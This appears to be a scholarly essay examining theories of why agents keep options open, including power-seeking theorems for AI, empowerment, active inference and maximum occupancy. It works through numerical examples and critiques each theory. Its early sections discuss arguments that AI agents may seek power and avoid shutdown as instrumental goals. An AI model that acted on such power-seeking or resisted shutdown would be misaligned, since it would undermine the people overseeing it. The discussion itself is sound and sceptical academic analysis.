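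The count also depends on what the settings refer to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has five possible actions. Suppose the character will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. Most goals about where the character ends up favour the ladder, because it can reach many more places if it survives. But if goals are about which action to take first, four in five favour an action that gets the character killed. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents with this second kind of goal less worrying, but also less useful. The mathematics doesn't show which kind of goal a given agent has.

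They speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget towards distant outcomes. An early algorithm called DQN never left the first room of the game under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward couldn't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores well would fetch a sword from another room if the sword were worth more than the key nearby. They also warn against treating the reward as the trained system's goal. Turner had argued separately that rewards change a network during training, but that this doesn't ensure the network will pursue reward in new situations. If so, we can infer little about a trained system from a theorem about most reward functions until someone finds out what goals, if any, its training produced.

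### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, thinks this inference fails. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to make that much, because it would take too much time and he might not succeed. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources on the way to the shop. Extra options can also be a burden, since a long menu takes longer to choose from and having more choice than other people may cause resentment.

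Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. Infinitely many desires favour each of any two acts with different expected consequences, so the answer depends on how probable those desires are. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep one's desires as they are, or allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. This fairly sceptical analysis still supports option-keeping, but only as a weak tendency, because an act counts as favoured if an agent with random desires is more than 1/n likely to choose it from n acts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

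In an online exchange, Gallow wrote that critics should object to his way of spreading probabilities over desires, and he asked them to propose a better one. Nobody picks an animal's desires or a machine's objective at random, so the objection seems a good one. It applies equally to counting reordered goals.

Options can also be hard to rank. A car gives access to some places and a boat to others, so we can't say which gives a traveller more power without knowing where they might want to go. For this kind of reason, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of little use for predicting behaviour, except that of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

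An agent can also pursue some power without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would serve many of his goals and that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner's framework could represent these concerns by giving low rewards to states in which somebody has suffered. But rewards structured this way are very different from randomly assigned ones, and a claim about most assignments needn't hold for them. Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't support the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is compatible with the weaker claim that goals often give agents a reason to keep some options open.

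### When waiting pays

So far the agent has known its goal and its world, and only the observer has been uncertain. Economists have studied agents that are uncertain themselves. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a planner's decision about whether to develop a wild area. The planner can preserve the area now and develop it later, but can't restore it after developing it. If the planner expects to learn more about the benefits of preservation, preserving the area now has an extra value, because the later decision can use that information. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, but a planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with today's best estimates will leave it out.

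A small example shows where the value comes from. An agent can have X or Y, but not both, and can't change its mind afterwards. X is worth 10. Y is worth either 16 or 4, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which tomorrow. If it chooses today, it can expect 10 from either. If it waits, it will take Y when Y is worth 16 and X otherwise, which gives an average of

½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13.

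Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the agent loses less than 3 by delaying. The gain from waiting depends on whether the news could change the agent's choice, as other values of Y show.

| Possible values of Y | Best choice today | Expected value after waiting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 4 | X or Y, worth 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 11 or 9 | X or Y, worth 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 or 4 | Y, worth 17 | 20 | 3 |
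| 9 or 1 | X, worth 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, Y is uncertain but never better than X, so keeping Y available is worth nothing. Waiting would also be pointless if the agent could swap freely, because it could take X today and exchange it for Y tomorrow if Y turned out to be worth 16.

Once the agent knows what Y is worth, waiting longer can only leave it worse off. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the agent should wait for the news when 13γ is more than 10, which means γ above about 0.77. After learning that Y is worth 16, it can have 16 today or 16γ tomorrow, so it should take Y at once for any γ below 1. A more patient agent is more willing to wait for information, but it still has no reason to wait after the information has arrived.

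By contrast, an agent that maximised empowerment would never make this choice. While it waits, it can end up with X, with Y or still undecided, which gives it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and after choosing it has none. Marcus and Davis made a similar point about apes, which take the grapes in front of them instead of waiting for ever.

News may also arrive slowly. If the agent has a probability q of learning Y's value each day, it should keep waiting as long as a day's delay reduces its payoff by less than 3q, which is 0.3 when q is 0.1. Some uncertainty never ends. The shopkeeper with the till never knows what coins the next day's customers will bring, so keeping change makes sense for as long as the shop is open. An agent with goals can therefore keep *some* options open indefinitely, provided that new uncertainty keeps arriving and maintaining them sacrifices little. It should still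 use each option when the occasion comes, as the shopkeeper does when giving change.

The uncertainty can also be about the agent's own tastes. Somebody who books a restaurant in the morning may prefer one that serves both fish and steak, without knowing which she will want in the evening. In 1979, the economist David Kreps studied how people might rank such menus. He assumed that adding a dish never makes a menu worse, and that if a dish adds nothing to a small menu, it adds nothing to a larger menu that contains the small one. He proved that anyone whose ranking is consistent and meets these conditions acts as if the value of a menu M were

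V(M) = Σ u(best dish in M, taste s), summed over possible future tastes s.

Like Kreps's formula, Turner's POWER takes the best available result under each possibility and then combines the results, but the possibilities are goals instead of tastes. The diner in Kreps's formula is uncertain about her own tastes, whereas POWER may reflect only the uncertainty of an outsider who doesn't know the agent's goal. An agent that is certain of its goal and its world gains nothing from a high average over goals it doesn't have.

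Kreps's conditions show only that a person chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes. She could satisfy them simply because she likes long menus, so her choice of restaurant can't show whether she values options as a means. Her later behaviour is better evidence. If she values options as a means, she will order once she knows what she would like, and she won't pay to keep a dish on the menu that she is sure she will never order. Experiments have found people paying to keep options of little use to them, which this account of human behaviour doesn't easily explain.

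### Control over things that nobody wants

Empowerment ignores what an agent wants, but one might hope that it tracks the ability to achieve goals anyway. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, examine when it does. In their model, a robot assists a person who has one of N possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. They measure the person's ability to achieve goals with a quantity called individual power:

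I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g.

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay where delay matters. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger value gives more weight to goals that the person can achieve reliably. Someone who can choose any one of four goals and be certain of achieving it has an individual power of 2 bits.

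The link to empowerment runs through what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path that the world then takes, or how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by watching. If people usually get what they pursue, and no path satisfies two goals at once, an onlooker can usually tell the goal from the result. Individual power therefore guarantees a minimum of revelation. With two equally likely goals and a 90 per cent chance of achieving either, the minimum is 0.53 bits. Revelation in turn can't exceed empowerment, here the capacity from the person's actions to the whole path, because the goal can affect the path only through what the person does:

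minimum guaranteed by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

Someone who can reliably achieve any of four mutually exclusive goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment, but someone with that much empowerment may not be able to achieve any of them. Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A robot can either unlock the rooms or keep them locked and switch on a board with seven toggles that do nothing useful. With the board, the person can flip any one of the toggles or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different paths, or 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which allows 13 paths, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board, and the person couldn't enter any of the rooms.

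Revelation can mislead as well. Suppose an interface with two buttons gives people what they ask for 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever button they press. If someone swaps the wires, so that each button delivers what the other should, nobody ever gets what they want. Yet revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an onlooker who knows about the swap can infer people's goals from the results just as well as before.

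These counterexamples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. From every state, the person had eight actions and one step in which to reach one of five outcomes. All five outcomes counted as possible goals and nobody had swapped the wires, which favoured agreement between the measures. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation. In 41.8 per cent, the state with the most revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum, and hence the highest individual power. The measures tended to rise and fall together, and near-misses were common. The language model Claude carried out the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and the authors take responsibility for both. Readers can check the counterexamples by hand, but an independent run of the simulations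 would be useful.

Channel capacity equals the ability to reach goals in the simple case where actions have fully predictable effects and being in each distinguishable final state is a possible goal. The number of goals the person can achieve is then the number of final states they can reach, and the logarithm of that number is both their individual power and their ordinary n-step empowerment. Reachable final states that nobody could want still add to empowerment, but not to individual power.

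## Survival first: accounts that put self-maintenance before options

An agent that no longer exists can't achieve its goals or keep its options open. In the theories covered so far, survival is a consequence of something else. The agents that Turner and colleagues study avoid shutdown because it is only one end point among many, and occupancy agents avoid death because it would stop them moving. Other researchers start from survival. They view an agent first of all as a system that keeps itself going, and think it keeps its options open only as far as that helps it survive.

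### Staying within bounds

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Bodies regulate blood sugar through a similar process, which biologists call homeostasis. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, replaces the single target with a probability distribution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that this distribution assigns a high probability to the sensations an organism needs to have. These preferred observations represent the conditions in which that kind of system persists. A fish's distribution, for example, assigns a high probability to being in water and a low one to lying on a riverbank.

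The "surprise" of an observation o is −log P(o). A fish on a riverbank has a high surprise in this technical sense even if it saw the hook coming. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), agents must minimise surprise to stay alive. They can rarely calculate it, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense, so they minimise a quantity called variational free energy:

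F = −log P(o) + D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ].

Q(s) is the agent's guess about the hidden state of the world, and D measures how far this guess is from the best one the observation allows. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. An agent can lower F by improving its guess, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

To choose between plans, the agent estimates the expected free energy of each and prefers the lowest:

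G = expected surprise − expected information gain.

The information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change once it sees what happens. If two shelters are equally comfortable but a lizard can see from only one of them whether a snake is waiting outside, the information gain is higher at the shelter with the view. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls the two parts of G pragmatic value, which is high when the expected surprise is low, and epistemic value, which is the information gain.

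Suppose the lizard senses only whether it is cold, comfortable or hot, and its preferred distribution gives these states probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. It can spend the next hour in a burrow, where it will be comfortable whatever it does, or on a hillside, where it can aim for any of the three temperatures by choosing shade, half-shade or sun. One time in five on the hillside, the weather leaves it at one of the other two temperatures, with equal probability. The table gives the results in bits for a lizard that aims to be comfortable.

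| | Burrow | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 0.66 |
| Expected surprise | 0.03 | 1.35 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.92 |
| Expected free energy | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The lizard would learn something by going to the hillside, because it can't predict how warm it will be there. The value of this information doesn't outweigh the risk, so the lizard stays in the burrow. A lizard that maximised empowerment would go to the hillside.

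The active inference lizard would be indifferent between the burrow and the hillside if its aim were perfect, because it would always choose to be comfortable and would gain nothing from being able to make itself cold or hot. A hardier lizard, with preferred probabilities of 0.1 for cold, 0.8 for comfortable and 0.1 for hot, would go to the hillside, where its expected free energy would be zero, compared with 0.32 bits in the burrow. The number of options worth having therefore depends on how narrow the agent's bounds are.

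### When survival calls for options

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from a drive to persist, which Spinoza called *conatus*. An agent that can die, in a world where it can't undo every change, has to cope with threats that it can't list in advance. A lizard whose burrow might flood, for example, is safer if it has somewhere else to go. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that an agent that can die should seek control over everything that bears on its survival. They measure this control by empowerment, which Polani, one of the co-authors, helped to invent. A dead agent has no empowerment, so they expect agents with more of it to be better, on average, at staying alive.

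This makes survival the aim and options the means. But empowerment counts control over anything the agent can sense, including the useless toggles on the board that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagined. The argument relies heavily on the words "bears on its survival", and nothing in the formula for empowerment corresponds to them. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a research programme and do not test this link. Their argument does give a mortal agent good reason to be wary of changes that it can't reverse.

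### Kiefer's argument

Kiefer argues that each of the three theories describes maximising entropy under a constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is control, because only variety that the agent's actions control counts.

Active inference seems to work the other way, since the agent tries to avoid surprise. Kiefer points out that if every plan leads equally close to the preferred observations, only the information gain distinguishes the plans. The average information gain is also a mutual information, between the hidden states of the world and what the agent senses. He takes up an earlier claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which the agent can ignore risk. Bringing the preferences back adds a second constraint, that the agent must stay within its bounds. As the lizard example shows, this constraint can reverse the agent's choice.

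Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had proved that an agent minimising expected free energy has no reason to vary its actions except to break ties. Kiefer replies that this holds only if one considers expected free energy alone. In a broader version of the theory, the agent also treats its own plan, π, as something to infer, and minimises

F = E[ G(π) ] − H(π).

The second term rewards uncertainty about which plan it will follow. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G(π)), with G in nats, which resembles the exponential rule that occupancy agents follow. If the first lizard had only the two plans in the table, it would choose the burrow 57 per cent of the time. If it had to choose one place for ten such hours, the difference in G would total 4 bits, and it would be 16 times as likely to choose the burrow as the other place.

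Maximum occupancy is the hardest to fit into the scheme, because its formula contains entropy and no constraint. Its agents nevertheless look for food and run from cats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute this to death being an absorbing state, which offers no further entropy. Kiefer objects that this is true only of a simple model. When a real animal dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its molecules scatter, so entropy rises. An agent that valued entropy wherever it occurred should therefore find death attractive. In his view, occupancy agents avoid death because of a constraint built into the model, which separates the agent's actions from the states of the world at the outset and gives a dead agent nothing to do.

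### Is survival derived or built in?

The corridor with a drain can test this argument. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that chooses freely between left and right forever earns a total of 10 bits. Suppose the drain breaks up the robot and keeps shuffling the pieces, so that they are equally likely to be in any of eight arrangements at each step. If the entropy of states has the same weight as the entropy of actions, the broken robot earns 3 bits per step, or 30 bits in total, so an intact robot should head for the drain. If only the entropy of actions counts, the drain is worth nothing and the robot avoids it.

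Even when only actions count, the result depends on how the modeller describes death. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention that a dead agent can be modelled as unable to act or as acting without effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use the first description. If the robot in the drain could still issue the commands "left" and "right" to no effect, it could choose between them at random for ever and earn 10 bits. Every other square would then also have a value of 10 bits, so the robot would move at random everywhere and soon fall into the drain. Its empowerment in the drain would be zero under either description, because empowerment counts only actions that change what happens.

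Occupancy theorists can fairly reply that a dead animal cannot act. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) treat the body as a source of boundary conditions on behaviour, so a dead agent's lack of choices is a fact about its body, not a preference. They also name survival as another possible objective at the top of the hierarchy, which might be directly related to generating movement. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) discuss Kiefer's view that the survival constraint is explicit in active inference and implicit in maximum occupancy, and they describe the implicit mechanism in much the same way. They stress that their agent needs no strong assumptions about which states are good.

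So survival follows from maximum occupancy, though not from entropy alone, provided that the agent values its own choices and that a dead agent has none. Kiefer's word "constraint" is also too strong for these agents, since those that valued noise accepted shorter lives to get more of it.

Active inference doesn't guarantee survival either. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated an active inference agent that had to find food, and they had to set a cost for being dead. If the preferred distribution gives the dead state a probability p, and the agent stays dead for ever, the total discounted cost is

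G⁺ = −ln p / (1 − γ).

With p at one in a million and γ at 0.99, this comes to about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three values:

| Cost of death | Probability of death it implies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ranks near-starvation above a full store of energy |
| 100 | 0.37 | Avoids death and still varies its behaviour |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives far longer, but varies little and keeps to a small area |

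These results hold for agents that choose with a fair amount of randomness. Agents that almost always took the best action behaved much the same at all three values. The researchers used 100 for their main simulations because the agent then both survived and explored, although the rest of their model gave death a probability of one in a million. In this simulation, how strongly the agent put survival first depended on a number the researchers chose.

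Kiefer also argues that the theories can be reconciled if an agent's constraints can change over long periods. He suggests that all agents would then maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the universe moves towards equilibrium and the boundaries between agents and their surroundings disappear. This may be true of the universe, but it can't explain why a mouse runs from a cat, since being eaten would remove the mouse's boundary sooner.

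### What an organism has at stake

In all these simulations, the programmer defines the agent's boundary, and the agent doesn't have to maintain it. The mouse, for example, remains a mouse whether or not it moves. Some philosophers and biologists think living things are agents in a deeper sense because they have to maintain their own boundaries.

In 1972, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way living cells maintain themselves. *Cognition from life* defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit. A cell's metabolism, for example, builds the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. Unlike a stone, which can last without any activity, a cell falls apart when these processes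 stop.

The philosopher Hans Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, since it can replace its molecules and remain the same organism, but it has to keep replacing them or it dies. On this view, an organism needs some options because it always needs more matter and energy from outside.

Autopoiesis by itself doesn't explain how an organism could do better or worse while still alive, because a cell either produces itself or doesn't. *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* recounts that Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity because the usual description of how a cell works had no obvious place for outside conditions that threaten it. An adaptive organism can register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act before it crosses them. *The Problem of Meaning* gives the example of a bacterium that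 swims towards chemicals it can metabolise and away from those that would block its metabolism. Sugar is good for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, because it helps the bacterium keep producing itself.

An organism can't keep every exchange with its surroundings open. *Pregnant Agencies* describes a permanent tension between producing oneself and staying distinct from the environment, in which too much of either would destroy the other. A cell would dissolve if it let everything in and starve if it let nothing in. It has to be selective about what crosses its boundary, so self-maintenance requires some options and rules out others.

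By contrast, Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a large disc that knocked another disc out of a tube. If they had switched off the force, the large disc would have stopped solving the puzzle, but it would still have been a disc. The occupancy mouse is a less clear case because it starves if it doesn't eat. But this happens because a rule in the program takes away its actions when a counter reaches zero. A programmer could delete the rule, and the mouse would carry on without food. A bacterium has no such rule, because its metabolism is part of what makes it a bacterium.

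This account seems to explain well why food matters to a bacterium, but it is weaker at explaining what organisms do. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Evolution can explain this, because the salmon leave offspring, but a drive to maintain the individual salmon can't. *Bringing Forth Within* raises a related difficulty about habits and ways of life: organisms create new structures as well as maintaining old ones, and an identity has to exist before anything can maintain it.

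### Agents that are not organisms

The enactive approach, which grew out of Varela's work, extends the account from life to the mind. According to *Levels and Norm-Development*, its supporters hold that life and cognition have the same type of organisation, so any account of cognition has to start from life. If they are right, a system with nothing at stake for itself isn't a cognitive agent, however well it performs.

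*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) disputes this. It grants that every intelligent agent so far has been an organism with a body, but argues that this doesn't show that intelligence requires one. An agent needs motivation, meaning something that ranks what it perceives as better or worse for a goal. Survival supplies such a ranking, but on this view it is just one difficult, long-running goal in a changing world, and other goals could supply one too. A chess program ranks positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and it can keep useful moves available without considering its own survival.

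An enactivist could answer that winning matters to the programmer or the players, not to the program. That may be right about whose goal winning is, but it doesn't show that a system needs to care about its own survival to choose well. A space probe descending into a planet's atmosphere can adjust its course and instruments to the conditions it meets, and send back its best measurements just before it burns up. It needs to stay in working order only until it has sent them.

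## Whether these accounts are free of goals

Nobody told the simulated carts to balance or the simulated mouse to eat, and the people who built them emphasise this. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his software "actually self-determines what its own objective is" and that, unlike almost any other AI, it doesn't need anyone to specify a goal. Jung and colleagues regard behaviour that looks intentional as a by-product of an agent trying to satisfy universal rules. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that internal signals, such as the level of an energy store, are enough for their agents to define their own sub-tasks.

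The strongest form of the claim is that a single formula, with no reward for any task, makes agents balance poles, look for food and use tools. Agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle come closest to this, having done versions of all three.

### What the modeller still chooses

Counting an agent's options requires first defining what counts as an option. Wissner-Gross and Freer say their theory has only two free parameters, but calculating the force also requires deciding which parts of the system it acts on, what the boundaries of the allowed region are and which variables make up a path. The other theories require similar decisions, and each decision can change what the agent does.

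| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Paths include the pole's momentum, so a spinning pole has less varied futures than an upright one | Paths include only its angle, so this argument against spinning fails |
| Sensors | The agent sees a box that it can push, so empowerment is higher near the box | It can't see the box, so empowerment is the same everywhere |
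| Actions | Walking into a wall isn't an available action, so an occupancy agent has more choice in the open | It is available, so walls take away no choices |
| Noise | With a little noise, empowerment is highest when a pendulum is upright | With none, every position gets the maximum score |
| Horizon | Looking 5 steps ahead, an empowerment agent prefers central parts of a maze | Looking 100 steps ahead, it has no preference |
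| Absorbing states | Falling is fatal, so an occupancy agent keeps the pole up | Falling is harmless, so it pushes the cart at random |

The list of actions matters a lot in the four-room world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not let the agent choose to walk into a wall, so it has nine actions in the open, six beside a wall and four in a corner, which allow at most 2.20, 1.79 and 1.39 nats of entropy per step. The food is in the corners, where the agent has the fewest actions, so it has a reason to leave once it has eaten. If bumping into a wall counted as an action, the agent would have nine actions on every square and would lose this reason. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this version and report that the change affected the agent's behaviour.

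The last row of the table follows from the formula. The occupancy agent on the cart has the same five pushes available whatever the pole's position. If neither a fallen pole nor the end of the track could kill it, it would always have five pushes, and random pushing would give it the highest possible score. It balances the pole only because the modeller made falling fatal. Jung and colleagues' pendulum had no such rule, but their empowerment controller still swung it upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call internal states and absorbing states "critical for generating interesting behaviors".

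Every model needs a description of the world, and choosing one isn't the same as choosing a goal. In these accounts, though, the choice of description can change the predicted behaviour, whereas describing a pendulum in degrees or radians doesn't change its predicted swing. For example, two modellers who agree about every physical fact of a room could still predict different behaviour because only one of them counts bumping into the wall as an action.

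### A hundred buttons

Suppose an agent in a hall has to enter one of two rooms and can't leave it afterwards. The first room has 100 buttons, which all ring the same bell. The second has two buttons, one that lights a red lamp and one that lights a green lamp. In either room, the agent presses one button at each step and senses only the bell or the lamp.

An occupancy agent that values only the variety of its own actions can earn up to ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats per step in the bell room and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats in the lamp room. Over an endless discounted future, the bell room is therefore worth ln 50/(1 − γ) more. By the exponential rule for choosing actions, the odds that the agent enters the bell room are

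50^(γ/(1 − γ)) to 1.

This is 50 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and 50⁹ to 1, or about two quadrillion to 1, at γ = 0.9.

An agent that maximises empowerment goes to the lamp room. In the bell room it hears the same bell whichever button it presses, so its actions carry no information about what it will sense, and its empowerment is zero. In the lamp room it can choose between two sensations, so its empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

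Most people would probably agree that the hundred buttons offer no real choice, but the empowerment agent's result also depends on the modeller. If the agent can also feel which button it is pressing, the 100 presses lead to 100 different sensations, its empowerment in the bell room rises to 4.61 nats, and it prefers that room. In assuming that the buttons "all do the same thing", the modeller had already made a decision about what the agent can sense. The modeller can also reverse the occupancy agent's choice by replacing the hundred buttons in the program with a single action called "ring the bell", which leaves the bell room with no action entropy.

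Occupancy theorists could reply that pressing different buttons takes different movements, and that their theory is about movement. This reply is reasonable for a baby that babbles with its hands, but it requires a rule for how finely to divide movements. If a programmer treats the left and right halves of each bell button as separate actions, the maximum rises to ln 200 ≈ 5.30 nats, although nothing in the room has changed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect their lists of actions with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal to do. They suggest that agents could treat affordances as actions, but do not address how an agent finds out which actions it has.

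Their own simulation of the agent and its pet contains something like one of these buttons. At β = 0, the agent gains nothing from the pet's movements, and the fence never blocks the agent. The lever still adds a fifth action to the four available in that corner, so the agent would find it just as attractive if it were disconnected from the fence.

Making β negative, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest as an approximation to empowerment, doesn't solve the problem. A negative β penalises actions with unpredictable results, but each bell button has a perfectly predictable result, so the penalty is zero and the agent still earns 4.61 nats per step in the room. The approximation rewards having many actions with predictable effects, even if they all have the same effect, whereas empowerment requires many different effects.

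### Entropy relative to a default

Relative entropy does remove the attraction of the buttons. With uniform choice as the default policy, pressing buttons at random yields 4.61 − 4.61 = 0 in the bell room and 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 in the lamp room, so the agent no longer prefers one room to the other.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this holds for any number of actions. With plain entropy, each available action has a weight of 1 in the equation for a state's value, so having more actions makes the state more valuable. With relative entropy, each action's weight is its default probability. These probabilities add up to one however many actions there are, so the preference for states with many actions disappears. So does the preference for staying alive, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that relative entropy would be self-defeating in their theory.

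They also consider a default policy that spreads its choices over the same fixed list of actions in every state, even when the agent is dead. This subtracts the same amount from every state's score, so it leads to the same behaviour as plain entropy. They find this default hard to justify because it includes actions that the agent cannot perform.

Rearranging the score for the uniform default, H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|, shows what plain entropy adds:

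H(A | s) = ln |A(s)| − D.

Here |A(s)| is again the number of available actions, and D is the distance between the agent's policy and uniform choice. An agent that only minimised D would wander at random. So when β is zero, any other behaviour by the occupancy agent comes from ln |A(s)|, which is a fixed amount for each state. In the four rooms, it is 2.20 in the open, less near the walls and zero when the agent is dead. A programmer could produce exactly the same agent by rewarding it with these amounts and penalising it for departures from randomness.

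On the cart, the fixed amount is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats for every step the agent is alive and zero once it is dead. The "dancing" agent is therefore equivalent to one that is rewarded for survival and prefers to act randomly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with an agent that was also rewarded for survival but had no preference for random action.

This makes it hard to call the theory free of rewards. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define an intrinsic reward as one that depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities with which the world changes state, and an extrinsic reward as one that depends on neither. The term ln |A(s)| depends on neither, so by their definition it is an extrinsic reward. They could fairly answer that nobody chose these amounts to make the agent do a particular task, and that the amounts follow from what the agent's body can do in each state. But then "reward-free"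 describes where the amounts came from, which nobody could confirm by watching the agent.

### No task reward, but an objective

An agent might be called goal-free because it gets no reward for the task that interests the observer, or because it isn't built to maximise anything. The simulated agents are goal-free in the first sense. Jung and colleagues' controller got no reward for an upright pendulum, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's disc got none for freeing another disc. This result is useful to an engineer who has to build a robot before knowing what its jobs will be.

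None of the simulations shows behavior without an objective, because each program estimates some quantity and chooses actions to increase it. For empowerment, Jung and colleagues call that quantity a "universal utility". When Wissner-Gross says that his software determines its own objective, he seems to mean intermediate aims, such as getting the pole upright. The software does find those itself, but he wrote the objective behind them, which is the same in every run. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use a more accurate term, "sub-tasks".

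Success without a task reward also shows less than it seems to if the world itself favours the task. In the cooperation puzzle, for example, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose masses and drag that favoured pulling together. They had a legitimate reason, which was to copy a test that psychologists give to animals, but different values might have produced no cooperation. Ball suggests reading such results modestly, like simple mechanical models that produce something that looks like walking. Such a model can show how little control walking requires without showing how people actually walk.

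### Grapes and marriage

In a New Yorker article of 6 May 2013, Marcus and Davis asked whether real creatures behave as the theory of causal entropic forces implies. Davis lists the article as *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* in *Writings for a general audience*. They pointed out that apes take the grapes in front of them instead of waiting forever to keep their options open. People deliberately restrict their options by getting married, and few would call them unintelligent for it.

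Marriage is a harder case for the theory. According to Inside Science, keeping a rod upright preserves all the futures that could follow, including those in which the cart later lets the rod fall. By the same reasoning, people should stay single, since a single person can still marry later. A defender could say, often correctly, that marriage opens up other futures, such as raising children together or buying a house on two incomes. But marriage leaves people with fewer options if options are possible partners, and more if they are things a couple can do together. A defender who picks the second meaning because people do marry can't then count marriage as evidence for the theory. The grapes raise the same problem. An ape that eats a grape gains energy for future movement, and an ape that saves it can still eat it tomorrow, so one could describe either as keeping its options open.

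A longer horizon answers part of this objection well. An ape that never eats will soon be dead and have no options, so an agent that looks far enough ahead should take the grapes. The occupancy agent does this when it goes to the food as its energy runs low. By the same reasoning, the agent should care less about food when its store is full. But a longer horizon would not explain why a well-fed ape might choose a grape over a duller food that would keep it alive just as long. If the ape also preferred a sweetened snack with no calories, a taste for sweetness would explain the choice better than any count of its future options.

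The other promising reply is that evolution has already fixed most of what the modeller would otherwise have to choose. An ape has particular hands, eyes and nerves, and biologists can measure what it can do and what it can tell apart. Whether the hundred buttons are different then depends on its sense of touch. Evolution could fix all this before the animal has any goals. In a simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, sensors evolved to suit an agent's surroundings, which illustrates how a body might come to fit a general objective.

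This reply is stronger for animals than for machines, whose designers choose the sensors and motors with some use in mind. But natural selection kept the senses that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, so the states an animal can distinguish reflect what mattered to those ancestors. An ape that can tell sweet from bitter, for example, may need no separate goal of finding sugar, because its sense of taste already separates many things to eat from things to spit out. Measuring the body also doesn't determine the time horizon or how much weight the animal gives to unpredictable outcomes.

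### A test with fixed descriptions

Researchers could make the dispute empirical by fixing their description of the agent and its world before they saw the behaviour. They might count two movements as different actions whenever the motors can reliably produce one without the other, and two situations as different states whenever the sensors can tell them apart. They would define death as damage that stops the motors. They could choose the time horizon and any weights using a few practice worlds, then keep them fixed.

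Other people would then design new worlds, preferably including some for which the theories make different predictions. One might be a room of identical buttons, another might have a door that locks behind the agent but leads to far more space, and a third might contain a machine that produces harmless noise. The researchers would publish their predictions in advance and compare them with those of simpler alternatives, given the same states and actions. The alternatives should include an agent with a reward for survival and a preference for randomness, since the occupancy agent amounts to that on the cart.

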